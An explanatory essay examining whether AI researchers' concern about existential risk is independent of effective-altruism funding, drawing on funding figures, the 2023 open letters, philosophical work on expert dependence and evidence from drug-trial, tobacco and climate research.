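# Do AI researchers outside effective altruism independently confirm existential risk from AI?

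## The dispute over money and AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Some of the best-known living computer scientists have publicly said they take it seriously, and since about 2022 people have argued over why. Critics hold that a few rich donors, most of them close to the effective altruism movement, funded the think tanks and open letters that made the idea respectable. Defenders answer that senior academics in several countries, including China, came to the same worry without needing those donors.

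### The movement and its funders

Effective altruists try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord became the best-known advocates of effective altruism (EA). In the early years, they talked mostly about global poverty and which charities save the most lives per dollar. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how EA organisations rank causes by how large the problem is, whether effort can make a difference to it, and how few others are working on it. AI catastrophe scores very well on size, since extinction would also rule out every later generation, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone worked on it. Whether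 effort can make a difference is harder to say, and Taillandier and colleagues found that funders relied more on the size of the possible reward than on evidence that the work would succeed.

Concern about AI risk is older than the effective altruism movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up advanced AI and from 2005 to study its dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Crary (2026) points out in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* that Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the argument to a wide readership, still before the large grants.

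Those came mainly from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the EA label now carries "a lot of baggage", but that EA's goal of using reason and evidence to help others remains "pretty core" to the foundation's work.

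Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began its AI risk programme in 2016 and had granted $330 million to the field by 2023, by Campos and Schiff's count. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the second half of 2026, the foundation reported $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than its total up to 2023.

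Other donors give far less than Coefficient. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that relies partly on guesswork, estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million in 2025 and that the next largest funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $35 million. Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the list's total. Sam Bankman-Fried was another large donor until FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022.

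Coefficient gave most of its money for AI safety after the spring of 2023, when the most famous warnings appeared, so that money can't have caused them. The smaller sums it gave earlier could have, because they funded one of the organisations that wrote the warnings.

### Two statements and a charge

In November 2022, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) in the magazine WIRED. Gebru wrote that EA had gained "alarming levels of influence", was driving the whole field's research agenda, and was creating a race to produce harmful systems in the name of safety. This complaint is about what people study and build, and it could be true even if every scientist involved were sincere.

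Nearly four months later, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They gave a mixture of reasons, asking whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and also whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The footnotes are just as mixed, citing both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on the harms of language models that Gebru had co-written. The letter has 31,810 signatures. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* highlighted Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell,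 a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the other statement, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories held that the world should make reducing the danger of extinction from AI a priority, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, headed the list. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted signatures from textbook authors and from AI professors at Chinese universities, and noted that no leader from Meta had signed.

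In *Doom, Inc*, a November 2023 investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic, Brownell (2023) described the letters as part of a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to convince lawmakers and the public. As evidence, Brownell cited funding from Open Philanthropy, which had given money to both non-profits and $30 million to OpenAI, paid for technology fellows in the US Senate, and made at least six grants to researchers at Canadian institutions. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who had refused to sign the pause letter, told Brownell that the statements were a deliberate push to change the Overton window, the range of opinions that count as respectable. The organisers wrote in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to change it.

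Other critics repeat a sum calculated by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, written at the end of that year, Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars from EA organisations to the "AI existential risk" field since 2014, excluding grants for nearer concerns such as privacy and fairness. The article links EA money much more strongly to the Center for AI Safety's statement than to the Future of Life Institute's. Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the center's funds, by Weiss-Blatt's figures, while the institute got nearly 90% of its funds from Musk. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Brownell that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with EA.

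This affects the larger total in circulation, which Weiss-Blatt raised above $1 billion in a later post on X by adding $665 million that belonged to the Future of Life Institute. That sum is more than half of the lower of the two revised totals, and it counts as EA money only if Aguirre is wrong. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to attack what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The $1 billion figure is now hardly worth contesting, because Campos and Schiff's figure and Coefficient's own for 2024, 2025 and August 2026 add up to about $1.2 billion from one foundation, although the figures differ somewhat in what they cover.

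The money certainly paid for institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a decade in which donors urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously and created a pipeline of people into AI labs, universities and the federal government. Berger doesn't dispute this. Asked about safety organisations such as Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, he said that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

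Sacks's allegation that the money bought public opinion is much less clearly true. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and blamed "propaganda money" for the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, replied persuasively to Roytburg that most people's fears about AI, such as cheating, bias and job loss, are not the ones the billionaires talk about. If a campaign about extinction had swayed the public, extinction would probably be among people's main fears.

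### What the defenders are claiming

The online primer *Experts are highly concerned* gives the bluntest form of the defenders' answer. It lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell as leading academics "who are not selling anything" and who agree that the risks are major. A companion page, *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?*, adds Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, who wrote a paper on the risks of advanced AI with Hinton and Bengio in 2023.

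But "not selling anything" answers people who suspect AI companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous. It doesn't establish independence from effective altruism, because an academic with nothing to sell may still hold an EA grant or, even without one, have learned the whole argument from Bostrom.

The reply can mean three different things, which is part of the problem. It can mean that serious concern exists without EA money, that scientists became concerned through separate reasoning, or that their concern supports the field's particular framings, especially misaligned superintelligence. A misaligned superintelligence would be far more capable than people and would pursue goals its makers did not intend.

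The easiest claim to establish is that some researchers are concerned about AI risk without having received EA money, because a few well-documented cases are enough. Bengio told Brownell that he had no affiliation with either non-profit and did not identify as an effective altruist. Readers can check statements like this against grant records and dates, but such checks can't rule out EA influence across a whole field. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that the abundance of EA funding had probably influenced junior academics who were moving into the area. Even if Cho is right about all of them, his point would not apply to Hinton, who was famous long before EA had a name.

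Grant records are little help in judging whether people reasoned separately about AI risk. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a small Canadian group on AI governance, began reading books in 2015 that persuaded him AI was the defining issue of his generation. Among them was a collection that Bostrom co-edited, with an essay by Yudkowsky. L'Allié's first grants from an EA fund came in 2022. He wasn't paid to adopt his belief, but it came directly from the movement's founding texts. Bengio has described a book by Russell as a turning point in his own awareness of the risk, and Open Philanthropy funds Russell's research centre. Being persuaded by a book is not disreputable, but two people persuaded by the same book did not reach their conclusions independently. Estimates of the risk can also depend on other people's views. Hinton has said that he privately puts the existential risk above 50% but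 lowers his estimate to between 10 and 20% because others disagree. Judging how separate anyone's reasoning was requires knowing what they read and whom they worked with, which is why some researchers map the field's co-authorships and citations.

The two statements offer little support for the field's framings. The extinction sentence contains no threat model (an account of who or what does the harm and how), so a scientist who fears that terrorists will design a virus with a chatbot's help and one who fears a runaway superintelligence can both sign it. The pause letter offers even less support. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed it because of job losses and the taking of people's data. He thinks the idea of AI wiping out humanity has little scientific basis, and he decided not to sign the extinction sentence. Weiss-Blatt also observes that many signatories of the pause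 letter did not believe in existential risk, so its 31,810 signatures do not measure how many people do.

Some critics question how AI risk is framed more than anyone's sincerity. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that a focus on humanity's survival looks neutral, because nobody favours extinction, but directs attention towards imagined catastrophes and away from present harms that are harder to count. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that researchers have raised a similar suspicion about a survey of AI experts, because the group behind it had EA funding, which may have shaped how it asked about existential risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers share the concern. If these critics are right, funding can influence the debate by affecting which questions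 are asked, even if everyone answers honestly.

### Why the source of a belief matters at all

Even if the critics' accounting is entirely correct, it doesn't follow that AI is safe, just as a scientist with no financial conflicts isn't necessarily right. Philosophers call judging a claim by its source instead of the reasons for it the genetic fallacy. Adelstein made this point to Roytburg, saying that some wealthy people thinking a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

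But most people can't weigh the reasons for themselves. If an engineer paid by a ferry company warns that a bridge is about to fall, a second engineer can inspect the bridge, and then the first engineer's salary no longer matters. A driver who can't read a load calculation has only the first engineer's word, so the salary matters a good deal. The engineer might have given the same warning about a sound bridge, which makes the warning weaker evidence than it seemed, though it doesn't show that the bridge is sound.

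Most voters and legislators know too little about AI to judge its risks for themselves, and EA's chief grantmaker was once in the same position. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. In a passage that Taillandier and colleagues quote, he said that he knew too little about AI to trust his own intuitions, and that among the people who ought to know better, "few explicitly endorse your mission". Four years later Open Philanthropy reversed the decision. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had led Karnofsky to conclude that no established field had the relevant expertise, and his foundation began paying to create it. Anyone who now wants to check, as Karnofsky did, whether experts share MIRI's concerns has to set aside those whom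 that money trained and look to people who were already established before it arrived.

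## When agreement among experts counts as evidence

Suppose a reader finds ten AI researchers who became known before EA funding arrived, and all ten fear a catastrophe. How much more convincing they are than one such researcher depends on how each of them came to worry. If nine of them took the tenth's word for it, their agreement adds little to the tenth's opinion. Philosophers have argued for 25 years about when a second expert's agreement adds evidence, and most of them use probability theory.

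### How opinions add up

Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. They measure how strongly an expert's opinion supports a claim by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the expert would hold the opinion if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the expert would hold it if the claim were false. An expert who answers five out of six yes-or-no questions correctly, whether the true answer is yes or no, has a ratio of 5/6 to 1/6, or 5. Bayesians multiply the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio to get their new odds.

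Barnett's *Belief Dependence* works through the simplest case. A reader who starts at even odds and hears one such expert should be 5/6 confident (about 83%). If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, the odds rise by another factor of 5, to 25 to 1, or about 96% confidence. A sceptical reader who thinks the odds are 100 to 1 against a claim should move to about 5% after one expert, 20% after two and 56% after three. A few independent experts can overturn a lot of initial doubt, so it matters a great deal whether they really are independent.

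Two experts' opinions are independent, in the sense used here, if knowing one would not help someone who already knew the truth to guess the other. Reliable experts will often agree even when their opinions are independent, because they both tend to be right.

### Gurus, followers and people who check

Laypeople who hear experts disagree may be tempted to count heads. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. To work out what a follower's agreement is worth, Goldman considered two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim. Their joint likelihood ratio is the product of two fractions:

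P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)

P(Y believes it, given that X does, if true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does, if false)

The top fraction is X's likelihood ratio, and the bottom one is what Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so Y's fraction is 1/1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, however many blind followers there are.

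Goldman points out that Y might agree with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, and still add nothing if Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right. Y can achieve this by bypassing X altogether, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. But Y can also listen to X's reasons, think of objections X never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. So a researcher can learn the case for AI risk from Bostrom and still add to the evidence for it.

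The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson could reasonably assume experts are independent until someone shows otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. That seems right, so anyone who cites a long list of worried scientists should give the reader some reason to think those scientists are not just repeating other people's views.

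In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replied that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, and that even a follower's opinion can carry weight. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's overview of the debate, retells one of Coady's examples. Some sensible people rely on a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, a skill Coady calls meta-expertise. If so, their trust gives a stranger some reason to trust the forecaster too.

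Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely beforehand, and the stranger thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). A forecast of rain then makes rain 70% likely. Next, a neighbour who knows nothing about weather repeats the forecast. If this neighbour trusts 80% of good forecasters and only 20% of useless ones, the chance of rain rises to 82%. A second neighbour who vetted the forecaster separately would raise it to about 88%. More neighbours could never raise it above 90%, because their trust is only evidence that the forecaster is good, and even good forecasters are wrong 10% of the time.

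So Coady's argument holds, but only for followers who chose whom to follow and were competent to choose. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues, they would know better than anyone which colleagues to believe. AI researchers are similarly placed to judge each other, but they have less evidence to go on because nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction.

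Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and argued against the independence requirement itself. Barnett retells her argument with a story about a logic exam, in which Anna writes one answer and Beth writes another, which Chad copies. If Chad checked Beth's working, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement gives an onlooker some evidence. If he copied without thinking, he is being irrational, and the onlooker can ignore him for that reason. Lackey concludes that a special rule about independence is unnecessary in either case. Alves and Posselt add a case closer to the dispute over AI, in which two experts separately read a new book in their field and find it convincing. Both depend on the book, but someone who hears from both experts has more evidence than someone who hears from one, because each expert used their own knowledge to judge it.

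Barnett accepted most of these verdicts in 2019 but thought they didn't refute the rule. In his own counterexample, millions of people tell a chicken's sex by watching how it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. None of them is irrational or copied anyone else, and each may have discovered the method alone. But if a million of them call a chicken male, an onlooker should be only 90% confident that it is, the same as if one of them had said so, because they were certain to agree.

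For Barnett, then, the weight of agreement depends on whether an informed onlooker should have expected it in advance. If the onlooker could have predicted the second opinion with certainty from the first, the second adds no evidence. This also explains Lackey's cases. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her answers but corrects half of her mistakes without changing any of her right answers. Because he might have disagreed with her, his agreement is some evidence that she is right, and it should raise an onlooker's confidence in her answer from 83% to 91%. If he had worked alone and been as reliable as Beth, his agreement would have raised it to 96%.

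Agreement counts as evidence only if the experts could have disagreed on the merits and not just by chance, so Goldman's condition still matters. Barnett also imagines a Chad who rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what this Chad will write, but his answer adds no evidence for anyone who has already seen Beth's.

Barnett's account has an odd consequence that I would expect both sides of the AI dispute to find useful.

 

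If Beth and Chad look for chances to disagree, or have such different strengths that they seldom make the same mistake, their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement of two independent experts. By this reasoning, the strongest support for either the worried or the sceptical side comes from a reliable researcher who joined it after looking for reasons to reject its view.

When an argument has changed someone's mind, Barnett would ask how likely a good argument was to persuade that person and how likely a bad one was. Bengio's reaction to Russell's book is strong evidence for its argument if a book with worse arguments would not have persuaded him, and weak evidence if any well-written book by an eminent colleague would have.

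It also matters which opinion an expert reports. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, distinguishes what experts believe after considering everyone else's views from what they assert based on their own reading of the evidence. A doctor giving a second opinion, for example, is supposed to set aside the first doctor's diagnosis. A tally of expert opinions should therefore use Hinton's estimate of the risk from his own reading of the evidence, because his lower figure already takes into account the views of other people on the list.

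Dellsén also argues that, other things being equal, agreement is a better guide to truth when the experts are more autonomous. That is plausible, but his proof assumes that autonomous and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. If they were equally likely to agree on a false one instead, the dependent group's agreement would be the better guide. The proof is therefore no substitute for finding out how the experts in question go wrong.

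### Shared evidence and shared patrons

Experts can also agree because something outside the group affected all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann study this possibility in *Independent Opinions?* (2013) using jury theorems, which concern how likely a majority is to be right. In the classic theorem, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, each juror is right more often than not, and the jurors are independent once the truth is fixed. The probability of a correct majority then approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 jurors and about 98% with 101.

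Dietrich and Spiekermann think the independence this theorem needs is rare. In one of their examples, sunny weather makes every juror see the good in the defendant, so they all lean towards acquittal even if they have never spoken to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore use a weaker assumption, that jurors are independent once the truth and all the common causes are fixed.

Real juries are more likely to meet this condition, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Some problems are "hard", meaning that the circumstances mislead everyone, as when all the witnesses lie. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, jurors who are right 90% of the time on easy problems are right 10% of the time on hard ones. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority rises only as far as the probability that the problem is easy. If 70% of problems are easy, one such juror is right 66% of the time,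 and even an infinitely large jury is right only 70% of the time. Similarly, if a thousand worried AI researchers all rely on the same misleading evidence, adding another thousand who rely on it won't correct the error.

Shared evidence is less of a problem than a shared patron, and Dietrich and Spiekermann's method of drawing causes as arrows shows why. In a trial, an arrow runs from the crime to the fingerprints and from the fingerprints to each juror's opinion. The temperature of the courtroom may also affect every juror, but no arrow runs from the crime to the temperature. If the defendant had been innocent, the fingerprints would probably have been different and the temperature the same.

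Suppose the fingerprints are 20 times as likely if the defendant is guilty. If the jurors reason perfectly from the fingerprints alone, their verdicts together give an onlooker a likelihood ratio of 20, whether there are two jurors or 200. (If they reason imperfectly, extra jurors help by catching misreadings.) If all the jurors had voted to please a rich friend who wanted a conviction regardless of guilt, the ratio would be 1. Similarly, if a patron would have paid for the same conclusion about AI whether or not AI was dangerous, and the money alone determined what the experts said, their agreement is not evidence.

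Real patrons are rarely that indifferent to the facts. If Open Philanthropy weighed the arguments well before choosing its cause, its choice is some evidence that the arguments are good, much like the trust of the people who watch Coady's forecaster. But grantees who merely went along with that choice would be repeating the foundation's judgement, so a reader should count them all as about one opinion. A patron can also pay people who already agreed with it, in which case their views get more attention but nobody has been persuaded.

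### What ten experts are worth

Most groups of experts are neither clones nor strangers, so it would help to have a number for the cases in between. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* complains that philosophers who argue over whether majorities matter have not estimated how much harm dependence does. Statisticians have a simple formula for a closely related problem. If n people estimate some quantity, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, then the average of their estimates is as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

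n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance, which measures how widely estimates scatter. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Correlated errors cancel less well, so the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large. With ten experts and r = 0.3, that factor is 3.7, so the ten count as about 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent experts.

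| Number of experts | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Upper limit (1/r) | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is r, any number of them is worth at most 1/r independent experts, or about 3.3 when r = 0.3. At that correlation, adding an eleventh expert to a group of ten raises the total from 2.70 to 2.75. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's would add a full 1, as long as the reader gives the outsider proper weight instead of one vote in eleven. One such outsider therefore adds more evidence about whether AI is dangerous than another page of signatures from the same group.

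The effective number of experts can also be used to estimate their joint likelihood ratio, by raising one expert's ratio to the power of that number. The result is exact if the errors follow a bell curve, every pair of experts is equally correlated and everyone reports the same thing. Otherwise it is only a rough guide. Ten independent experts with a ratio of 5 each would have a joint ratio of 5 to the power of 10, or nearly ten million. With r = 0.3, the joint ratio falls to about 77, and adding more experts could never raise it above 214. A ratio of 77 is still strong evidence, so experts' testimony can keep much of its value even if they influenced each other.

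The formula relies on generous assumptions. It treats all experts as equally accurate and weights them equally. The correlation, r, has to be between their errors, since two people who agree because they are both right share no error. Those errors also have to average to zero over many questions. If a fashion or a funder raises everyone's estimate by the same amount every time, averaging doesn't reduce that bias, and r may not reveal it.

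The biggest difficulty is finding r. That would take a long list of similar questions with known answers, and no such list exists for existential risk. The 0.3 in the example is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure for AI researchers.

Even the right value of r wouldn't show why experts' judgments are correlated. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, consider two doctors who give the same diagnosis. They may have used the same test results, had similar training or talked to each other, and any of these could produce the same correlation. A patient would want to know which it was, because a new test would help if both doctors relied on a faulty result, but if their training was at fault, it would help more to see a doctor who trained elsewhere.

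### Four routes to the same worry

An AI researcher's concern could come from new AI systems, from ideas, from colleagues or from money. These are the main arrows:

```
real danger of AI --> behaviour of new AI systems --> researcher's concern
books and arguments --> researcher's concern
colleagues' opinions --> researcher's concern
donors' money --> researcher's concern
donors' money --> books and arguments
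donors' money --> colleagues' opinions
```

Of the paths to agreement, only the one through new AI systems starts from the danger itself. Ideas can also lead researchers toward the truth, because critical readers are more likely to accept a good argument than a bad one, but how much this helps depends on the reader. Money appears three times because donors can influence researchers who never receive a grant, by paying for the books they read and the jobs of the people they talk to.

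The diagram is too simple, because researchers persuade each other and the arrows between colleagues should run both ways. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem doesn't apply when one person's opinion causes another's. Pilditch and colleagues argue that the usual Bayesian networks can't properly represent sources who talk among themselves, even in small groups and with unlimited computing power. We therefore can't use the diagram to calculate how much evidence a researcher's concern provides, but it does suggest what to look for.

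A grant can have caused someone's concern only if the grant, or at least the hope of one, came first. Money therefore can't explain why a researcher spoke out before any was available. But speaking out afterwards doesn't show that money was the cause, because donors look for people who already agree with them. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. Another would use the collapse of FTX, which cut off Bankman-Fried's grantees for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. If their concern depended on the money, it should have faded faster than the concern of people whose donors stayed solvent.

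Teachers who suspect copying look for identical wrong answers, since right answers would match anyway. Similarly, two researchers may both call AI dangerous without sharing a source, but if they use the same strange thought experiment or repeat the same dubious statistic, they have probably read the same things. If a researcher became worried because of their own experiments and describes the danger differently from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that would be good evidence that they reached their view independently.

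If concern spreads through colleagues, it should pass from person to person within laboratories and groups of co-authors, even when AI is changing little. But people also choose co-authors who think like them, so a cluster of worried collaborators doesn't by itself show that concern spread among them. The evidence would be stronger if researchers became worried after joining a laboratory where their colleagues already were, and those who joined a laboratory with unworried colleagues did not.

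A new AI system, on the other hand, should change many people's minds at about the same time, including people with no ties to donors or to each other. It should have the most effect on researchers who have studied the system closely, and a disappointing system should make people less worried. Timing alone can't establish why people changed their minds. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about a week before the pause letter came out, so a researcher who began to worry that April could have been reacting to GPT-4, the letter or their colleagues' alarm.

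## Follow-the-money arguments in climate science, medicine and tobacco

Researchers can measure whether money changes what experts conclude, and in medicine they have done so hundreds of times since the mid-1990s. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that medicine suits such studies because most reports of drug trials declare who paid, and trials within one field are often similar enough to compare. Data this good hardly exist for AI risk, so the older cases are the best guide to how much readers should worry about who funds research.

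### How sponsors affect drug trials

The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, so if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry studies would. Industry studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

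The usual checks on a study's methods, which are supposed to make its sponsor irrelevant, missed a problem with industry-funded medical studies. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between these and other studies in how they randomised patients or followed them up, and the industry studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). But the industry studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

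Company-funded trials may show better results because companies mostly pay to test drugs that they have good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then paid for trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three that had other funding. Across all the pairs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

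Oostrom found that companies do test better drugs, and that they also pick weaker drugs to compare them with. Neither can explain the 49%, because it comes from comparing trials of the same pair of drugs. Differences in dose, trial length and patients' age also explained very little of it. Most of it arose because companies' trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them.

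The published record can therefore mislead even if every trial is honest. Suppose a company runs ten fair trials comparing its drug with an equally good rival, and each drug wins five. If the company publishes all five wins but only one of the losses, doctors will read that its drug won five trials out of six.

A reader can't tell from the 1.27 alone how far to discount a sponsor's favourable result, because that also depends on which drugs get the extra favourable results. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies favour 60% of the working drugs and 20% of the useless ones. A favourable result is then three times as likely for a working drug as for a useless one. If sponsorship makes favourable results 1.27 times as common for both kinds of drug, that ratio is still 3. If all the extra favourable results go to useless drugs, it drops to about 1.4, so even then dismissing sponsored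 research outright would discard some evidence.

### What the tobacco companies bought

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Reviewers summarise other people's studies, so those writing at about the same time had much the same evidence. Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and authors with links to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. After controlling for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that an industry link multiplied the odds of a "harmless" verdict by 88.4, the most extreme figure in this literature. Nothing else they examined made a clear difference.

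The 88.4 figure is a ratio of odds, which people sometimes misread as "88 times more likely". If 10% of unaffiliated authors found no harm, their odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives nearly 10 to 1, or about 91%, so affiliated authors would be about nine times as likely to find no harm. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477.

The figure doesn't show whether the industry changed anyone's mind or just hired people who already doubted the danger. Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, and Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses them to describe how the industry used its money. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London describe a proposal for teams of scientists in key countries, organised with the help of American lawyers, to "keep the controversy alive". Law firms chose research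 projects, including some on whether genes, stress or low-protein diets might account for illness that others blamed on smoking. Companies also hid unwelcome findings. Much of this didn't require bad science, because even a sound study of stress and health could draw attention away from smoking.

Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review, so the review isn't independent of the tobacco research. Oostrom, an economist who used new data and a different method, provides a better check on both than another Bero paper would. Anyone can read the documents behind Bero's work, so the fact that the American Cancer Society helped to fund it is a weak objection.

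The effect is far bigger in the smoking reviews than in drug trials. This may be because a trial follows a protocol, whereas a reviewer has to decide what conflicting studies add up to. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, another paper Bero co-wrote, found a similar pattern in reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight: three of the four reviews with sweetener industry money had favourable results, against one of 23 without industry money. Four reviews are too few to prove much. But if money has the most influence on work that relies on judgement, that is awkward for the AI debate, because most writing on existential risk consists of judgement.

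### Do climate scientists follow the grants?

Sceptics of climate science turned the argument on governments. Public agencies pay for climate research, they said, and alarming findings bring in more grants, so scientists produce alarming findings. (The statistician Edward Wegman, in a 2006 report to Congress, suspected friendship more than money and mapped who wrote papers with whom.)

The timing of the predictions counts against the charge. The RealClimate blogger eric (2011) pointed out in *Berkeley earthquake called off* that scientists expected the warming decades before anyone could observe it. In 1959 Bolin and Eriksson predicted from basic chemistry that burning fossil fuels would add a lot of carbon dioxide to the air, well before measurements at Mauna Loa had shown it happening.

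A follow-the-money argument also implies that scientists with different funding should reach different conclusions, which people can check. Tobacco's critics could point to scientists without industry money who looked at the same evidence and reached a different answer. If grants were producing the reported warming trend, a competent team with other backers should have found less warming.

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, formed such a team in 2010 with his daughter Elizabeth. His doubts dated from 2009, when someone leaked emails from the University of East Anglia, which has one of the three main groups that estimate global temperature. Five official and university investigations in Britain and the United States rejected the charge that the scientists had manipulated data, but Muller kept calling what they had done misconduct.

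In his *Statement to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology*, Muller (2011) described his technical worries to Congress. The three groups used at most 22% of about 39,000 available weather stations, and their choice might have favoured stations that had warmed. Many American stations stood beside buildings or car parks, as the sceptical blogger Anthony Watts had documented, and cities had grown up around others. Scientists also adjusted the records, sometimes by hand, when a station was moved or its thermometer was replaced.

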